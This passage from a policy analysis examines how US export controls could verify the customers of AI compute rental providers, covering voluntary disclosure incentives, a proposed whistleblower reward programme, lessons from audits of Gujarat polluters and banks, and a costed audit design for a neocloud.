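Secrecy also leaves honest people unable to correct mistakes. Takáts mentions a false money-laundering report about Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader. Such a report can reach many readers because 464 American agencies can use FinCEN's search tool. Officials searched its data nearly 64 million times in the 2025 fiscal year.

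Businesses also worry that reporting would expose details of their training to competitors. Fist asked whether a French AI laboratory would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to collect them. The proposal included "the model of the primary AI used in the training run accelerators". Fist took this to mean the AI model, but the garbled wording may have meant the model of chip, which the provider already knows. A report limited to the customer's ultimate parent, chip-hours and dates would reveal much less and still serve export control.

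### Confessing before someone else talks

A provider may discover that it has been serving a bad customer. If it stays silent and has a 5% chance of being caught, a $400 million fine costs it $20 million on average. If it confesses, the penalty is certain, so confessing saves it money only if the government cuts the fine by more than 95%.

If the chance of detection is 50%, staying silent costs a company $200 million on average, so a penalty discount of just over half is enough to make disclosure cheaper. BIS already reduces penalties for voluntary disclosure. In 2024 it also changed its penalty guidelines so that deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against a company.

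Paying employees to report violations could make detection more likely, because they see things that inspectors rarely do, such as an instruction to leave the "ultimate owner" box empty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward tips about export violations. Under the Senate text on Congress.wiki (2026), a person whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30% of the amount collected.

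The largest civil fine for an illegal deal with the model's customer would be about $6.7 million, so someone who reported the deal could earn between $670,000 and $2 million. The salesperson's commission on that customer was about $100,000.

Foreigners could claim the reward, which matters because most data centres covered by the remote access rule employ people abroad. Informants could report anonymously, at least until they claimed the reward. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in an American court for reinstatement and double back pay, although this may be of little help to employees abroad, such as a technician in Johor.

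Compliance and internal audit staff, who know the most, would face extra conditions. They could generally collect only if they had told the company's senior compliance or legal officers, or their own supervisor, and then waited 120 days. The wait would give the company time to fix the problem or report it first. The bill makes exceptions, for example when an employee reasonably believes that the company is obstructing an investigation.

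*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a paper by IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that the whistleblower programme would probably pay for itself. It points to the similar programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Some of those cases might have come to light without a reward. Chip cases also differ from the SEC's because many violators are abroad. If BIS can't collect a fine from a bankrupt Malaysian neocloud, the informant gets nothing.

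Informants may also wait years for their money. A Justice Department programme announced in October 2026 pays $10,000 to $30,000 as soon as prosecutors file charges, according to Holland & Knight's *DOJ Launches First Fast-Track Whistleblower Rewards* (2026), but it covers health care and government benefit fraud, not chips. FinCEN has run a reward programme for tips about banks since 2021 but still needs a final rule before it can take applications for awards. FinCEN evaluated 198 new tips and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year.

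The bill has broad support but does not appear to be law. A House committee approved its version by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The Senate took up an amended text on 20 May and passed it unanimously, sending it to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The Korea Times lists three chip bills that lawmakers were pressing to keep in the final defence bill in November, and this one is not among them.

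Even if the bill passes, it will reward only tips about export violations. An employee at a data centre in Texas who noticed a customer preparing a cyberattack could not claim a reward unless the rental also broke export law.

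## Can outside auditors tell whether a provider knows its customers?

Officials hear from a whistleblower only if an employee decides to take the risk. An auditor examines a provider's customer checks even if nobody has complained. Outsiders could do three different jobs:

- **Procedure review:** the auditor reads the provider's rules, interviews staff and looks at what the sign-up form asks.
- **Sample re-check:** the auditor picks some customers and investigates their owners again, using its own sources.
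- **Shared verification:** one company checks customers itself, on behalf of many providers.

| What goes wrong | Procedure review | Sample re-check | Shared verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form never asks for the ultimate parent | Catches it | Catches it | Avoids it, if the verifier asks |
| The form asks, but staff accept blank answers | May miss it | Catches it, if it is common | Avoids it, if the verifier insists on an answer |
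| A customer submits a forged company record | Misses it | Catches it, if that customer is in the sample and the auditor contacts the register | Catches it, if the verifier contacts the register |
| A customer splits its order among ten providers | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it, if all ten use the same verifier |

Shared verification can catch the most, but a mistake by the verifier can let a bad customer into every provider at once. Resellers are a problem for all three approaches because the neocloud's files don't name the resellers' customers, such as Tamarind, the hypothetical Dublin start-up with a parent in Shenzhen.

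### When the audited company pays

Auditors have an incentive problem much like the provider's, because they earn money from providers that check their customers poorly. If the provider chooses the auditor, a strict auditor may lose the contract to a lenient one.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit, with visits in three seasons, from a firm they chose and paid. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

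The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
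- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the other plants, which kept the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. The results for particles in chimney smoke show how the auditors had been cheating:

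| Share of particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator mostly reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The average drop also depends considerably on a few very dirty plants, and would be smaller without the most extreme readings. They tentatively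 estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 of benefits.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, an auditor who is paid more but faces no repeat measurements can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

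Much of this should carry over to customer checks, because a second investigator can trace a customer's owners again just as an engineer can measure smoke again. Unlike smoke, however, a customer can deliberately mislead the people checking it. If Tamarind's owners have hidden themselves well, both investigators may stop at the same holding company, and a bonus for matching answers would reward them for making the same mistake.

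### What audits have achieved in banking

US law requires banks to have their anti-money-laundering programmes independently tested. The tester can be a bank employee, as long as that person doesn't run the programme. Examiners' guidance suggests a test every 12 to 18 months.

An audit does little good if nobody acts on its findings. According to prosecutors, TD Bank neglected its anti-money-laundering programme for years even though its internal auditors and regulators repeatedly raised concerns about how it monitored transactions.

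An outside monitor found a serious fault in Standard Chartered's transaction monitoring that the bank's own testing had missed. The British bank had to accept the monitor under a 2012 settlement with New York's financial regulator over transactions with Iran. In 2014 the regulator announced that the bank's system had failed to flag many potentially high-risk payments. It blamed inadequate testing and auditing by the bank, which paid a further $300 million.

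In another case, outside consultants found a problem but did not report it. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi hired PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, to review payments that might have broken US sanctions. PwC learned that the bank had told staff to remove information from payment messages that could have triggered sanctions alerts. PwC warned in a draft report that this could have affected the review, but removed the warning at the bank's request before the report went to the regulator. In 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and to stay out of some consulting work in New York for two years.

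Monitors required by a court case or settlement are more independent than consultants, though the bank still pays them. The Justice Department typically picks one from a list of candidates the bank proposes. The bank can't dismiss a monitor for finding problems, and prosecutors can use the findings against it. TD Bank had to accept a monitor for three years as part of its guilty plea.

There is little public evidence on how well monitors work, partly because their reports are usually secret. HSBC had a monitor for five years after a 2012 settlement over money laundering, and in 2017 a federal appeals court refused to let the public see the monitor's report. Monitors are also usually appointed after the harm has happened, so they are a poor model for checking a neocloud that nobody has accused of wrongdoing.

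### What exists for compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, contains the closest thing to a compulsory outside audit. For sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, it requires an independent laboratory to test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said, but it doesn't check who will use them.

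The conditions on customers rely mostly on what the recipient says. The exporter must get a description of the recipient's KYC procedures, which are meant to keep out military users and blacklisted companies, and send it to BIS. The exporter must also list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the recipient won't give banned parties access. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, so it could re-check customers, but the rule doesn't require BIS to do so.

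The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. But the exporter chooses the laboratory, so the laboratory has some reason to please the exporter. This matters less for chips than for customer checks, because BIS can easily have another laboratory measure the same chip. The testing may also serve a purpose unrelated to security. Foreign-made chips have to enter the United States to be tested, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that President Trump imposed a 25% tariff the same day on such chips when they pass through the country on their way abroad.

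BIS had previously tried a form of pre-approval that examined customers much more closely. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User authorisation, which let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, four government departments would vet each applicant. They could ask for a list of its current and potential customers, and would consider whether it agreed to on-site checks by US officials. Approved data centres had to report twice a year on their chips, their customers and what each customer used the computing power for.

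This came close to a sample re-check, since officials would have had the customers' names and could have investigated any of them. But the reports came from the data centre, and an official visiting it would have struggled to tell whether the customer list was complete.

The pre-approval scheme was still in place after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Initiates Rescission of AI Diffusion Framework*. The remote access rule of November 2026 removed the scheme, Holland & Knight reports. BIS still uses pre-approval in the United Arab Emirates, where it has been approving individual companies to receive advanced chips since July 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

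Other BIS measures encourage outside checks without requiring them. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, BIS guidance from May 2025 recommended that exporters ask a data centre for a written attestation and verify it independently if possible. The guidance did not ask for an audit. An auditor's report could give suppliers such as Nvidia the information that the remote access rule requires without showing them the customer list. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, National Law Review reports, so it could still specify what sort of audit it would accept.

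The Super Micro case shows how auditors may be deceived. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. They allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers. According to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment also alleges that they arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make the buyer's data centres look big enough.

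If the allegations are true, an auditor who counts boxes can be badly fooled. Running a calculation on the machines, or comparing the electricity bill with the number of chips, would be a better test.

### An audit for a mid-sized provider

Suppose a neocloud has 20,000 H100s. Thirty customers rent at least 200 chips each, 16,000 in total. Another 370 companies rent smaller amounts, and several thousand people have self-serve accounts. The audit design below draws heavily on the one used in Gujarat, and its numbers are illustrative.

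**Who appoints and pays the auditors?** BIS would approve a list of audit firms and randomly assign one to each provider. Providers would pay a fee per chip into a common pool, from which auditors would receive a fixed rate. Each auditor would stay with a provider for three years, because learning its systems takes time, and then move on. BIS can't order a Malaysian neocloud to accept an auditor, but it could make the audit a condition of a chip licence.

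The auditor would re-check all 30 large customers, who use 80% of the chips, and a random 60 of the other 370 companies. If the provider had done inadequate checks on 5% of the 370, the sample would have a better than 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. If the figure were only 1%, the chance would be about half.

A sample this size is much better for finding careless providers than for finding rare bad customers. If 2% of the 370 companies were bad, or about seven, the sample would include only one of them on average.

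The auditor should draw the sample from billing records, because a customer list prepared for the audit could leave someone out. The provider's 20,000 chips supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, and the provider should be able to account for all of them as rented, used internally or idle. For customers who come through a reseller, the provider's contract with the reseller would have to give the auditor access to the reseller's ownership papers.

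**Test purchases.** The auditor would also apply for 20 self-serve accounts in the names of real companies with different owners, much as researchers did with banks. If the provider let one company in five sign up without naming its parent, 20 attempts would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. For large contracts, the auditor would rely on the files.

The auditor would see contracts, ownership papers, bills and login records, but not customers' code, data or models. It would read these records on the provider's premises and take no copies. Its report to BIS would give the number of failed checks and name only customers whose recorded owners were wrong or who counted towards the remote access rule's limit.

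| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Review the procedures | 40 |
| Re-check 30 large customers, 10 days each | 300 |
| Re-check 60 smaller companies, 2 days each | 120 |
| Make 20 test purchases | 20 |
| Have a second firm repeat a fifth of the re-checks | 84 |
| **Total** | **564** |

At $2,000 a day, the audit would cost about $1.13 million. The first firm's bonus would depend on the second firm's results, and an auditor that gave many wrong answers would be removed from the list.

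If the auditor found a few bad files, the provider would have 60 days to correct them. If more than 5% of the sample failed, the provider would have to pay about $1.24 million for a re-check of the remaining 310 companies. If the provider hid a customer from the auditor, new chip shipments would stop until it passed, in addition to any fine.

Refusing an audit should carry the same penalty as hiding a customer. In Gujarat, roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed no audit in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for not filing. Penalties should also rise with the severity of the failure, because a regulator that punishes only the worst failures gives providers with moderately bad checks little reason to improve.

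### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

At the rental price and operating margin used earlier, 20,000 H100s bring in about $63 million a year in operating profit. The audit would cost a little under 2% of that. The cost is a more serious objection for small providers. Even a $300,000 audit would cost a neocloud with 1,000 H100s more than 9% of its yearly operating profit.

The per-chip fee would help small providers, because larger ones would cover part of the cost of auditing them. The larger providers would probably object to subsidising their competitors. BIS could also audit small providers only every third year, or exempt those that rent at most a few dozen chips to any one customer. With an exemption, though, a customer could split a large order among several exempt providers.

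Customers may worry more about secrecy than about cost, since rental records could reveal their training plans to competitors. Limiting the auditor to ownership and billing records reduces this risk, and banks and financial auditors already see similar contracts. But a provider abroad may have to obey local privacy law, and its government may object to an auditor chosen by the US government. Letting the local government approve the list of auditors would partly address this objection, but it might favour lenient firms.

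Skilled auditors are scarce because the work requires both tracing shareholders through Chinese company records and understanding a cluster's billing data. Few people can do both, so audit firms would need mixed teams. The number of auditors needed is still manageable, since auditing 100 providers of this size would take about 56,000 working days a year, or roughly 260 full-time staff.

Proper pay should attract some of them. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the reformed system than it could use, even though their work could be checked with repeat measurements. Training investigators for compute could take longer, so BIS might start with providers that serve many foreign customers through resellers.
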